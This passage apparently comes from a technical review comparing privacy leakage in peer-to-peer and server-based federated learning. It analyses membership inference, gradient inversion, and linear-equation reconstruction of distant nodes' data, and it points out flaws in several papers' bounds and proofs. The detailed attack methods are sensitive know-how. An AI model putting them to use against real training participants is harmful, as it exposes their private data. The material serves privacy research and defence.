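With two corrupt nodes, each honest node in the Petersen graph loses 0.10 bit for Gaussian data. In the other network, all eight honest nodes are fully exposed.

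*Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* compares random networks of the same size. In the Poisson networks, most nodes have close to the average number of links, while in the power-law networks, a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. Each node held 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the nodes trained AlexNet, an image classifier. The adversary corrupted the most connected nodes first and used the gradient sums of the honest components for membership inference.

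Across 5,000 simulation runs, the attack succeeded more often in both kinds of network as the share of corrupt nodes grew, and its success rate was higher in the power-law networks. The paper plots the success rates without listing them, so its text doesn't show how much the hubs add to the privacy loss.

The ranking also depends on the adversary knowing the network and being able to corrupt any node it chooses. In the two-hub example, corrupting any single node other than A leaves the rest connected, so an adversary that picked one node at random would do no extra damage nine times out of ten.

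The second experiment used gradient inversion to try to recover images from the summed gradients of components with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nodes. The network was random and had 50 nodes, each of which computed its gradient from a single image. The larger the component, the less similar the reconstructions were to the originals, as measured by SSIM. In one four-node component, two cat pictures were reconstructed poorly, which fits a known weakness of the attack when images share a label.

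For these five sizes, the Gaussian formula gives losses of infinity, 0.5, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05 bit per independent direction of the gradient. The blurred images do not confirm these values. Sixteen colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 49,152 numbers, and a large network's gradient has more entries than that, so the sum could still determine all the images even though the attack failed to find them.

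Both experiments give the attacker the component sums that the theorem predicts. They test how useful these sums are to an attacker, but not whether a particular protocol reveals them.

### When nodes learn only neighbourhood sums

Many peer-to-peer training methods give each node a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, rather than computing a total in every round. Secure aggregation hides the individual models, but belonging to a large honest component may not protect a node in this case.

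*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest attack, in which a corrupt node with only one honest neighbour subtracts the contributions it knows from the sum it receives and recovers that neighbour's model. In a chain of ten nodes with a corrupt node at one end, the honest component has nine members, but the corrupt node's neighbour is fully exposed. Corrupt nodes with several honest neighbours can sometimes separate the models by combining their different sums. This second attack fails when every node is linked to every other and all weights are equal, because all nodes then receive the same average.

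*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) examines repeated sums of this kind. In groups of 18 users, three corrupt nodes reconstructed private data 11 percent of the time, using an average of 8.8 sums each. The paper also proves that the number of corrupt nodes needed grows in proportion to the length of the network's shortest cycle, and that exact reconstruction is impossible in a network without cycles. The proof must exclude corrupt nodes with only one honest neighbour, because they can always find that neighbour's value by subtraction. Otherwise, the adversary has to cancel each unwanted value using another sum that contains it, and without a cycle some unwanted value always remains.

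For a global sum, a network without cycles is the worst choice, because every node with more than one link is a vertex cut.

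## Does removing the central server reduce the leak?

A central server receives an update from every participant, so one corrupt server can attack them all. Peer-to-peer learning has no central server, and its supporters often present this as a privacy advantage. Researchers have disputed that claim since 2022, first with experiments and later with mutual information.

The dispute concerns methods in which neighbours average their gradients or models. In a typical round, each node takes a gradient step from its current model, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages its own result with theirs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that most peer-to-peer methods average in this way, and they classed methods that solve a joint optimisation problem separately.

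### The experiments of Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a single corrupt participant that follows the protocol and knows its neighbours but not the rest of the network. They compare this participant with two adversaries in server-based learning, a corrupt participant under an honest server, which sees only the averaged model, and a corrupt server, which sees every update.

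The main networks were a grid of 36 nodes with four neighbours each and a real social network of 32 people with 5.74 neighbours on average. The nodes trained ResNet20, an image classifier, on equal shares of a public image set. For membership inference, the attacker measured how uncertain a model was about a record's correct label and counted the record as training data if the uncertainty was low. Systems with and without a central server learn at different speeds, so the comparison used models with the same generalisation error, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

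The attack worked better on models received from neighbours than on the averaged model a server sends to participants. The difference remained even when the generalisation error was close to zero, and disappeared only once all the nodes had the same model.

Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to how slowly information spreads. Suppose the nodes form a chain and each one averages its model with its neighbours' models, using equal weights. The second node's update enters the first node's model with a weight of 1/2, but the fifth node's update has a weight of only 1/54 when it arrives. Until the models agree, each one therefore mostly reflects the data of its own node and that node's nearest neighbours.

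In random networks of 36 nodes, membership inference became less accurate as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24. But having more neighbours also lets a corrupt node see more models, which it can combine. For example, it can subtract the average of its other neighbours' models from the victim's model to isolate what the victim's own data contributed. This works best late in training, when the models are similar.

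A corrupt node can also recover the exact gradient of a neighbour, the victim, in some cases. The victim sends its starting model minus a multiple of its gradient, so the attacker needs the starting model to work out the gradient. The attacker has it in the first round, when all nodes start from the same weights, and again once the nodes' models match. In between, an attacker linked to all of the victim's neighbours can compute the starting model by averaging messages it has already received. Pasquini and colleagues then used gradient inversion to reconstruct images from a batch of 16, with the same quality as a corrupt server would achieve.

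Participants that tamper with messages can do more. If one is linked to all of a victim's neighbours, it can send a model that cancels out the neighbours' models in the average and replaces the victim's model with one of its choice. Even when the attacker had to rely on the previous round's messages, it controlled at least 98.7 percent of the result.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no peer-to-peer network layout protects participants from each other as well as an honest server does. They also argue that a peer with enough connections is as powerful as a corrupt server, so removing the server replaces one potential powerful adversary with many.

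### Four views compared by mutual information

*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, by Changlong Ji and colleagues, calculates how much one exchange of gradients among n nodes leaks to a single corrupt party, either a server or a peer. Without protection, a server sees every gradient and a peer sees its neighbours' gradients. With secure aggregation, a server sees only the average of all gradients, and a peer sees only a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' gradients.

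Except for the unprotected server, the calculation also gives the adversary the gradient G_k of one node k. For each view, the paper averages the loss I(G_i; O) over all honest nodes i and over all possible positions of the corrupt node. If the gradients are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the result is

server ≥ peer > peer with secure aggregation ≥ server with secure aggregation

The first relation follows from counting how many gradients each adversary sees. If the network has n nodes and m links, a randomly chosen pair of nodes is linked with probability 2m/(n(n − 1)), the network's density. The average loss to a peer is therefore the density times the loss from full disclosure.

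For a peer with secure aggregation, let a_ki be the weight that corrupt node k gives to node i's gradient, and let A_k be the sum of the squared weights of all nodes except k. The attacker subtracts its own gradient, and the other nodes' gradients act as noise. By the Gaussian formula, node i loses

½ log₂(A_k/(A_k − a_ki²))

bits. The fraction a_ki²/A_k is node i's share of the total variance, and these shares add up to 1 over the n − 1 other nodes. The loss rises faster and faster as a node's share grows, so for a given total, the average loss is lowest when all shares are equal. In that case every node loses

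½ log₂((n − 1)/(n − 2))

bits, which is exactly the loss to a server with secure aggregation. This proves the last relation. The paper states that the two are equal if and only if every node is linked to every other, but equality also requires equal weights.

### Errors and infinite terms

The formulas printed in the paper contain an extra factor of 2πe inside the logarithm. The loss is the difference between two differential entropies that both contain this factor, so it should cancel. With ten nodes, the correct loss to a server with secure aggregation is 0.085 bit, but the printed formula gives 2.13 bits and never falls below 2.05 bits, however many nodes take part. The formula for the loss to peers contains the same extra factor, so the paper still ranks the two losses correctly.

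Without secure aggregation, the adversary receives exact copies of Gaussian gradients, so every non-zero term in the average is infinite and the first relation compares infinity with infinity. Only the number of exposed nodes can still be compared. If each of ten nodes has four neighbours, a corrupt peer sees four of the nine other gradients, while a corrupt server sees all ten. The paper's simulations show finite ratios only because they estimate the infinite terms from 1,000 samples.

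The second relation has the same problem in networks where some node has only one neighbour. Secure aggregation doesn't hide that neighbour's gradient from the node, so the loss is infinite with or without secure aggregation. The relation still holds for the number of gradients that nodes can read individually, because every connected network with more than two nodes has a node with at least two neighbours, and secure aggregation hides their individual gradients from that node.

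### Does a denser network leak less?

*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* makes opposite claims about how network density affects the leak when peers use secure aggregation. In its simulation section, it reports that the leak falls as the network becomes denser. In its section on attacks, it first describes the same trend, then says that privacy improves as density decreases.

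The formula settles the question. If the corrupt node has d neighbours with equal weights, each neighbour loses ½ log₂(d/(d − 1)) bits and the other nodes lose nothing in this exchange. For ten nodes, the losses per independent direction of the gradient are:

| Neighbours of the corrupt node | Loss of each neighbour, in bits | Average over all nine honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.111 |
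| 4 | 0.21 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.088 |
| 9 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

A denser network leaks less with secure aggregation, as described in the simulation section. The average privacy loss hardly changes, but a neighbour's loss is almost six times as high with two neighbours as with nine. Without secure aggregation, a denser network leaks more because each new link exposes another gradient.

### The image experiments

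The paper tests the ordering with gradient inversion. Ten participants trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the peer-to-peer case, the corrupt node had four neighbours and five non-neighbours. The quality of the reconstructed images, measured by SSIM, followed the predicted order on all three image sets, with the best images from the unprotected server and the worst from the server with secure aggregation. In a second test, the images from unprotected peers improved as the network's density rose from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1, and at full density they were about as good as those from the unprotected server.

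This experiment does not use the same view as the formula. In a single exchange, a corrupt node learns nothing about nodes that are not its neighbours. In the experiment, however, the attacker also got the average gradient of the five non-neighbours, or the average of all honest nodes when secure aggregation was on. A node could calculate these averages only after many exchanges had spread the gradients through the network.

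The experimenters also chose which gradients or averages to attack in each case. Gradient inversion usually produces worse images from an average over more participants, so the SSIM scores mostly confirm that averages are harder to invert. They do not rule out that a corrupt peer could learn more than the averages it was given.

### The reply to Pasquini and colleagues

*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* raises two objections to the earlier study. First, the study assumes an honest server, although the lack of a trusted server is a main reason for peer-to-peer learning, and it implicitly excludes honest nodes two steps away from the attacker. Second, it relies on a single membership attack of a kind that other researchers have found unreliable. In the paper's own tests on unprotected systems with and without a server, two membership attacks gave results that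 were inconsistent with each other.

The objection about the honest server explains most of the disagreement. A corrupt participant under an honest server sees its own gradient and the average of all gradients. A server with secure aggregation has the same view, which the paper ranks as the least revealing. The paper's own inequality therefore implies that a corrupt peer learns more than a corrupt participant under an honest server, as Pasquini and colleagues argue. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion because it compares the corrupt peer with a corrupt server.

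The point about nodes two steps away applies only to part of the earlier study. Recovering a gradient in the middle of training requires the attacker to be linked to all of the victim's neighbours. The membership attack has no such requirement, and the 36-node grid included honest nodes two steps away from the attacker.

### What repeated averaging reveals

The four-view calculation covers one exchange, but peers average many times, and each message carries information from more distant nodes too. Suppose four nodes in a chain hold the numbers 2, 5, 11 and 20, and node 1 is corrupt. In each round, each middle node averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, and each end node adds 2/3 of its own value to 1/3 of its neighbour's.

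| Message from node 2 | Value | Number that node 1 can now work out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | node 2 holds 5 |
| Second | 6 | node 3 holds 11 |
| Third | 7 | node 4 holds 20 |

The second message is the average of 2, 5 and node 3's number, so node 3's number must be 11. The third message is the average of the values that nodes 1, 2 and 3 held after the first round. Node 1 knows that its own value was 3 and node 2's was 6, so node 3's must have been 12. That 12 is the average of 5, 11 and node 4's number, so node 4's number must be 20.

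The one-exchange formula gives a privacy loss of zero for nodes 3 and 4, but over the whole run node 1 learns their exact values without ever communicating with them. If the protocol had revealed only the sum over the honest component, node 1 would have learned only that the three numbers add up to 36, which leaks 0.29 bit about each for Gaussian data.

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) turns this into a general attack. The corrupt nodes know the network and its weights, so every message they receive gives them a linear equation in the private numbers. They solve these equations for as many of the numbers as possible. The network and its weights alone determine which numbers they can find, so a designer can check this before anyone sends data.

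Some nodes remain partly hidden. For example, if two nodes have the same links and weights, their numbers enter every message as the same sum, so the attacker cannot separate them. Small changes to a network can have large effects. In one example, the attacker could reconstruct only two of four nodes, but adding a fifth made all of them reconstructible. El Mrini and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which nodes can be reconstructed from the shape of the network.

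In random networks of 20 to 100 nodes, a single attacker could typically reconstruct data from many nodes beyond its own neighbours. More nodes were exposed when there were more links or attackers. An attacker's success correlated strongly with its number of neighbours (rank correlation 0.94).

Secure aggregation in each neighbourhood does not stop the attack. In every round, the corrupt node learns the weighted average that becomes its own new value. These are the same values that a node connected only to the corrupt node would receive without secure aggregation, and the chain example shows how much a node with one neighbour can learn.

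### From averages to training

Training is harder to attack than averaging a fixed set of numbers, because the gradients change every round and each change adds unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues assume that a node's gradient is a constant plus random noise, and estimate the constant by least squares. They then reconstruct the data from the estimated gradients.

In one experiment, 31 nodes, each with one CIFAR-10 image, formed a line with the attacker at one end. The nodes trained a single-layer model, for which a data point can be calculated directly from its gradient. The attack produced recognisable images from nodes up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network and handwritten digits, it was accurate up to 26 steps away. In a network of 15 Florentine families linked by marriage, most nodes could reconstruct the data of a large proportion of the others, except those at the edge.

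These results depend on conditions that favoured the attacker. Each node held only one image, the attack started when the model was close to convergence, and the learning rates were very small, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. With larger learning rates, the gradients changed too much between rounds and the reconstructions failed. The experiments therefore show that distance alone does not protect a node, but they do not show that such attacks would succeed throughout ordinary training.

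The attack also needs precise messages. If each averaging step weights each value by one third, data from a node 28 steps away first reaches the attacker with a weight of about 10⁻¹³. Rounding or a little noise would hide such a small contribution, but nearby nodes would still be exposed.

Corrupt nodes can recover honest nodes' models with less knowledge if there are enough of them. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu and colleagues consider groups of corrupt nodes that see only securely aggregated sums and do not know the honest nodes' weights. Recovering the models from one round of sums is a known problem in cryptography, where the solver must find both the hidden numbers and how they were combined. A unique solution requires at least as many corrupt nodes as honest nodes whose models are still unknown, and the corrupt nodes' sums must be different enough from one another. In the first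 round, the group can also recover each honest node's update, because all nodes start from the same model. In later rounds it recovers only the models, because it does not know what the honest nodes started from.

This work shares two authors with *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. The ordering in that paper covers only one corrupt node and one sum.

### Membership inference when neighbours change

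Both sides of the dispute mostly studied fixed networks. In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 150 nodes that either kept their neighbours or regularly swapped places in the network. Their observer sees every node's current model at regular intervals and attacks each model separately. The observer sets the attack threshold using the victim's real training data, so the results are an upper limit for this type of attack.

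With two neighbours per node, changing networks were more accurate and harder to attack than fixed ones. When the models reached their best test accuracy, the membership attack was right for 72.0 to 98.8 percent of records in fixed networks, depending on the dataset, and for 67.0 to 94.6 percent in changing ones. By the earlier inequality for attack success, an attack accuracy of 98.8 percent implies a leak of roughly 0.91 bit, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether a record was in the training data, and 94.6 percent implies about 0.70 bit.

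The advantage of changing neighbours shrank as the number of neighbours grew. On CIFAR-10, a changing network with 10 neighbours per node did about as well as a fixed one with 25, while sending 40% as many models. Membership inference was more successful when participants had different kinds of data, and changing the network did not fully offset this. Models that overfitted early in training remained vulnerable even after their generalisation error fell.

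Touat and colleagues attribute the benefit to faster mixing, which makes each model less specific to its owner's data. This fits the finding by Pasquini and colleagues that models leak more when they disagree. Touat and colleagues show how to make peer-to-peer learning safer, but their study does not include a server-based system, so it does not establish that peer-to-peer learning is safer than using a server.

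Changing neighbours can also help an attacker who keeps old messages. El Mrini and colleagues point out that a corrupt node then connects directly to more nodes over time, and that their attack still works if the node knows the weights in each round. The membership experiments do not measure this risk because their observer attacks one model at a time.

### Adding noise to the messages

Noise can limit what any of these attacks achieves, and the amount needed depends on who sees the messages. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, distinguish two guarantees. Local differential privacy assumes that the adversary sees every message, as an eavesdropper on open channels would. Pairwise network privacy measures what one participant's view reveals about another's data. Because it accounts for the messages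 that the adversary never receives, the nodes can add less noise for the same nominal guarantee.

In *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2025) analyze repeated averaging with independent Gaussian noise at every node. They give a condition on the averaging weights that a designer can check by computation. If it holds, the differential privacy guarantee against a group of observing nodes matches that of a trusted central aggregator but does not improve on it. In their realistic test cases, the upper and lower bounds on the guarantee agreed to within a few percent.

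### Which party is corrupt?

When the server is honest and only participants are corrupt, each participant learns only its own data and the average. Any peer-to-peer protocol that gives everyone the same average must leak at least this much. Pasquini and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for exact averages even if their membership attack is unreliable. Peers that stop before the average has spread through the network can leak less about distant nodes, but their result is less accurate.

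At the other extreme, a corrupt server without secure aggregation sees every gradient, so no group of peers can learn more in the same exchange. A single corrupt peer usually sees less, as the four-view comparison shows, but that comparison's count of exposed neighbours is valid only for one exchange. After repeated averaging, the peer may reconstruct most of the network.

The comparison also assumes one corrupt party in each system, but a peer-to-peer network has more parties that could expose a given participant. Suppose each server or peer has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt. In an unprotected server-based system, a participant's gradient then has a 1 percent chance of being exposed. If a participant in a peer-to-peer network has four neighbours, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 3.9 percent. The server would have to be about four times as likely to be corrupt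 as a peer for the two risks to be equal. However, a corrupt server exposes every participant at once.

| Who is corrupt | View in server-based learning | View in peer-to-peer averaging | Which leaks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant, with an honest server | the average | neighbours' messages, and often data from further away | server-based |
| The server, compared with one peer | every gradient | neighbours' messages, and often data from further away | peer-to-peer, though repeated averaging can remove most of the advantage |
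| The server, compared with one peer, both with secure aggregation | the sum over all participants | one neighbourhood sum per round | server-based |
| An eavesdropper on open channels, without secure aggregation | every gradient | every message | neither has a clear advantage |

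## Can peer-to-peer optimisation hide individual gradients?

Peers that average their models or gradients must reveal them, or at least their sums, to their neighbours. Yu and colleagues (journal version 2025) studied a kind of peer-to-peer learning in which the nodes send neither. They concluded that its privacy loss never exceeds that of server-based learning and is lower when the nodes train neural networks. Pasquini and colleagues had found no such advantage for peers, but they tested averaging, so the two results do not directly conflict.

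The protocol keeps an honest node's gradient out of the messages, as long as the node has an honest neighbour. But it reveals exactly how that gradient changes from one round to the next, and these changes can be enough to recover the data.

### Training as a constrained problem

Each node i keeps its own weights w_i and measures the model's error f_i(w_i) on its own data. Together, the nodes

minimise f_1(w_1) + f_2(w_2) + … + f_n(w_n), subject to w_i = w_j for every link between i and j

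In a connected network, these constraints force all nodes to end up with the same model.

Two standard methods for such problems are ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) and PDMM (the primal-dual method of multipliers). Both attach two auxiliary variables to every link, each as long as the list of weights. On the link between i and j, node i uses z_ij and node j uses z_ji. Let b_ij be 1 if i is smaller than j and −1 otherwise, let d_i be the number of neighbours of node i, and let ρ be a positive constant that affects the speed. In round t of PDMM, node i first chooses its weights:

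w_i(t) = the w that minimises f_i(w) + Σ_j b_ij z_ij(t)·w + (ρd_i/2)·‖w‖²

It then computes a new auxiliary variable for each neighbour j:

z_ji(t+1) = z_ij(t) + 2ρ b_ij w_i(t)

The first step fits the node's own data, while the auxiliary variables pull its weights towards those of its neighbours. ADMM differs only in the second step, where it averages the old z_ji(t) with the new value. This makes it slower, but it converges for every convex problem, whereas PDMM is guaranteed to converge only if the problem is differentiable and strongly convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so neither guarantee applies, although both methods work in practice.

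At the minimum in the first step, the derivative is zero. If g_i(t) is the gradient of f_i at w_i(t), then

g_i(t) + Σ_j b_ij z_ij(t) + ρ d_i w_i(t) = 0

Anyone who knows a node's weights and auxiliary variables can therefore calculate its gradient. If the nodes sent their auxiliary variables over open channels, an eavesdropper could do this.

To prevent this, the nodes choose random starting values z_ij(0) with variance σ_Z² and exchange them once over encrypted channels. From then on, node i sends only the difference z_ji(t+1) − z_ji(t), without encryption, and the neighbour adds this to the value it already holds. An eavesdropper can add up the differences too, but doesn't know the current value without the starting value.

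### Noise that circulates

This method, subspace perturbation, also protects averages. Li, Heusdens and Christensen (2020) showed in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation* that part of the noise stays in the auxiliary variables without ever affecting the weights. The rest disturbs the weights at first, but they still converge to the correct solution.

A triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 shows how the permanent part works. Adding a random number r to both variables on each of the links 1–2 and 2–3, and −r to both variables on the link 1–3, leaves every node's weights unchanged. The weights of node 1 depend on its auxiliary variables only through the sum b_12 z_12 + b_13 z_13, which changes by r − r = 0. The corresponding sum changes by −r + r = 0 for node 2 and by r − r = 0 for node 3. The second step of PDMM then copies z_ij into z_ji, and since both contain the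 same noise, it remains in the next round.

The noise circulates around the triangle, which requires a closed loop. In a star, each outer node has only one link, so its sum stays unchanged only if the noise on that link is zero. The same reasoning, applied from the outer nodes inwards, rules out permanent noise in every connected network without a loop. These are the connected networks with fewer links than nodes, so the condition for permanent noise is at least as many links as nodes. A star with n nodes has only n − 1 links, and Yu and colleagues conclude that ADMM or PDMM would bring no privacy benefit in server-based learning.

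However, when a node's neighbours are all honest, only the non-circulating part of the starting noise, which disturbs the early weights, hides its gradient. The adversary cannot remove this part because it never learns the starting values on links between honest nodes. The circulating part doesn't hide the gradient because it cancels in the node's sum, and the equation for g_i(t) contains only that sum.

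This part of the noise also exists in networks without loops. In a star network, a corrupt server has the starting values on every link, so each participant is fully exposed. If the server is honest, an adversary made up of an eavesdropper and some corrupt participants does not know the honest participants' starting values. It can calculate the sum of their gradients, but no individual gradient if there are at least two honest participants. To hide its gradient, a node needs an honest neighbour, which may be a server, and the number of links does not matter.

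*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimisation using Stochastic PDMM* (2023) notes that when nodes update at different times, no part of the noise stays untouched, yet privacy is at least as good as when all nodes update together. This result fits the explanation above.

### What the adversary can work out

Yu and colleagues show that an adversary that controls at least one node and reads every open channel can calculate three things about an honest node i.

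It starts with the weights. Subtracting two successive messages on the same link, one in each direction, gives

[z_ji(t+1) − z_ji(t)] − [z_ij(t) − z_ij(t−1)] = 2ρ b_ij [w_i(t) − w_i(t−1)]

so the adversary knows how much every node's weights change in every round. At the end of training, all nodes hold the same model, which a corrupt node also has. By working backwards from it, the adversary finds all weights of all nodes in all rounds.

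Next, it puts these weights into the equation for the gradient. The only unknown terms are the starting values on links to honest neighbours. The adversary therefore knows a noisy gradient for every round:

g_i(t) + N_i, where N_i = Σ b_ij z_ij(0) over the honest neighbours j

The noise N_i is the same in every round. Subtracting one round from the next removes it and gives the exact change in the gradient, g_i(t+1) − g_i(t).

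Finally, the adversary adds up the noisy gradients over an honest component. On each link inside the component, the starting values affect this sum only through their difference, z_ij(0) − z_ji(0). The adversary already knows the weights, so it can calculate that difference from the first messages. It can then subtract the noise and obtain the exact sum of the component's gradients in every round.

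In a small example, nodes 1 and 2 are honest, and the noise that the adversary cannot remove is 50 for node 1 and −50 for node 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of node 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient of node 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy gradient of node 1 | 54 | 53 | −1 |
| Noisy gradient of node 2 | −51 | −49 | 2 |
| Sum of the noisy gradients | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The adversary can get the correct changes and sums from the last two rows of noisy gradients and their sum, but it cannot tell whether the first-round gradients were 4 and −1 or, for example, 0 and 3.

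The remaining noise works like the cancelling masks of secure aggregation, except that secure aggregation draws new masks in every round. This protocol leaks the changes because it uses the same masks throughout training.

When nodes only average private numbers, reusing the masks does not weaken privacy. The error is then f_i(w) = ½(w − X_i)², so the gradient is w − X_i and its change between iterations is w_i(t+1) − w_i(t), which does not contain X_i. For other problems, the change usually depends on the data. In 2020, Li and colleagues concluded that subspace perturbation gives close to perfect privacy for optimisation in general if a node has one honest neighbour. They reasoned that each message on its own becomes independent of the private data as the noise grows, but they did not account for what two messages with the same noise reveal together.

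### The two bounds

Let O_server be the adversary's view in server-based learning and O_peer its view in the peer-to-peer protocol. The main theorem of Yu and colleagues states that

I(X_i; O_server) ≥ I(X_i; O_peer) ≥ I(X_i; V)

where V consists of

- the data and gradients of the corrupt nodes
- the weights of every node in every round
- the change in each honest node's gradient from every round to the next
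- the sum of the gradients over each honest component in every round

According to the theorem, the first two losses are equal if σ_Z² is zero, and the last two become equal as σ_Z² grows without limit.

The lower bound follows from the data processing inequality, since the adversary can compute everything in V from its view. To show that large noise reaches this bound, the proof uses a lemma about masked values g(X_i) + R_i in which the noise R_i is independent of the data. If each masked value alone reveals nothing, then the masked values and the sum of the noise together reveal only the sum of the g(X_i). The lemma does not quite fit the protocol, because the starting noise also changes the weights at which the nodes compute their gradients, so the gradients are not functions of the data alone.

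For the upper bound, the proof sets σ_Z² to zero, which removes the masks. The adversary then sees all weights, all gradients and the corrupt nodes' data. Its view in the server-based setting contains the same kinds of information.

If the lower bound is reached, the difference between the two systems is

I(X_i; O_server) − I(X_i; O_peer) = I(X_i; all honest nodes' gradients in every round | V)

This privacy gap is the information that the individual gradients add for someone who already knows their changes and sums. If there is only one honest node, the sum over its component is its own gradient, so the gap is zero. The same is true of any node with no honest neighbours, even if there are honest nodes elsewhere, because the adversary learns its gradient directly.

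The adversary sees noiseless functions of the data in both systems, so for continuous data both losses are usually infinite and the subtraction on the left is often meaningless. The conditional form on the right can still be well defined, and it is zero whenever V determines X_i.

### One symbol for two sets of weights

A more serious problem with the theorem is that Yu and colleagues treat the weights in both systems as the same random variables, writing W for both in the appendices. But server-based training and PDMM produce different weights from the same data. With a server, all participants have the same weights in every round, and the weights follow the average gradient. With PDMM, each node has its own weights, which also depend on the random starting values.

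According to the proof of the gap formula, everything in V can be calculated from the server-based view. This would require the gradients at the weights that PDMM would have visited. The server has only the gradients at its own weights, and it would need the private data to calculate the others.

The inequality can fail. Suppose each private record x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the error of a one-weight model is ½·max(0, 1 − w·x)². If server-based training starts at w = 5, the gradient is zero for both values of x, so the weight never changes and the server learns nothing about any record. In the peer-to-peer protocol, the random starting values sometimes put a node's first weight below ½, where the gradient depends on x. The adversary learns the weight and the later changes in the gradient, so the privacy loss is above zero.

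A weaker statement does hold. The adversary's view of a PDMM run reveals no more about X_i than a list of all the weights that run produces, all gradients at those weights, and the corrupt nodes' data. The starting values influence the run only through certain sums at each node, and the list determines those sums. So the masks never increase leakage compared with the same run with all gradients visible. This leaves open whether PDMM leaks less than server-based training.

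In most realistic cases, a server that sees every gradient probably does learn at least as much, because the example above depends on an unusual starting point and gradients at one set of weights are usually about as revealing as gradients at another. This is plausible for typical training, but the proof does not establish it.

### A server that also gets an encrypted start

The choice of baseline also favours the peer-to-peer system. In the server-based system, every participant sends its gradient over an open channel without secure aggregation, so the eavesdropper sees all gradients even if the server is honest. The peers, in contrast, may exchange secret random values before training.

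Yu and colleagues consider adding an encrypted exchange at the start of the server-based system, but only to hide the initial weights. They correctly find that this would not help, because a corrupt participant learns the final weights and can work backwards from them. Participants could instead use the exchange to agree on masks for their gradients.

| What the adversary learns about honest participants | Server, no masks | Peer-to-peer optimisation | Server with secure aggregation and new masks each round |
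|---|---|---|---|
| Individual gradients | all | none, for nodes with an honest neighbour | none, with at least two honest participants |
| Changes in individual gradients | all | all | none |
| Sums of gradients | all | one for each honest component | one for all honest participants |
| Weights | the shared model | every node's own model | the shared model |

The last column describes what the messages contain, which is not quite the same as what an adversary could infer over many rounds. In every row, secure aggregation still reveals fewer quantities than the peer-to-peer protocol. This protection is only computational when the masks are expanded from short seeds. If participants reused one full-length mask in every round, the server would learn the sums and the changes, much like the adversary in the peer-to-peer protocol.

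The masks therefore provide most of the privacy that is attributed in the theorem to the absence of a server. Peer-to-peer optimisation still has practical advantages, since it needs no central machine and its masks are part of the training method.

### Logistic regression: one change reveals the input

Logistic regression predicts the probability p that a record's label ℓ is 1 rather than 0. It adds a bias to a weighted sum of the record's inputs x and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a node holds one record, its gradient is (p − ℓ)·x for the weights and p − ℓ for the bias.

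From one round to the next, p changes by c, while x and ℓ stay the same. The gradient for the weights therefore changes by c·x and the gradient for the bias by c. Unless c is zero, dividing the first change by the second gives x. For example, if x is (0.5, 2) and p rises from 0.60 to 0.65, the adversary sees changes of (0.025, 0.1) and 0.05, and the division gives (0.5, 2).

Both systems fully expose the inputs, and Yu and colleagues conclude that there is no privacy gap between them. They confirmed this with 60 nodes, each holding one record of two numbers. In every round, the reconstruction error from gradient changes was about as low as the error from full gradients.

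The adversary can also determine the labels, even though each label cancels out of the change. Once it knows every x in an honest component, it can compute the sum of ℓ·x over the component from the gradient sum. This is the sum of the inputs of all records labelled 1. With continuous inputs, practically only one set of records has that sum. Finding it could take a very long search in a large component, but mutual information does not depend on computing time, so the labels still count as exposed.

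With several records per node, each change is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a single division no longer recovers an input. The adversary can still search for records that fit the changes in all rounds.

*Privacy Analysis of Decentralized Federated Learning* (Yu, 2023) proposed stopping training early as one defence. The nodes' final weights then still differ, so the adversary starts its backward calculation from a slightly wrong model. Yu's master's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, calculated gradient changes over two rounds from the weights themselves, so those calculations are sensitive to this error. The later formula for successive rounds uses only the changes in the weights, which the messages reveal exactly, so early stopping would not protect the inputs in the example above.

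### Tests on neural networks

Yu and colleagues had no formula for the gap in neural networks, so they compared attacks. They placed 50 nodes at random, linked nearby ones, and had each node train a network with two fully connected layers, usually on two images. They then tried to recover the images by gradient inversion, either from full gradients, as in the server-based system, or from what the peer-to-peer protocol reveals.

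The first experiment tested how much starting noise the peers need. It used handwritten digits and a component of two honest nodes, and raised the variance σ_Z² from zero to 10⁻⁴. From about 10⁻⁵ upwards, the noisy gradients gave worse images than the gradient changes or the gradient sum, and a digit 8 was hardly recognisable. The noise did not reduce the trained model's accuracy.

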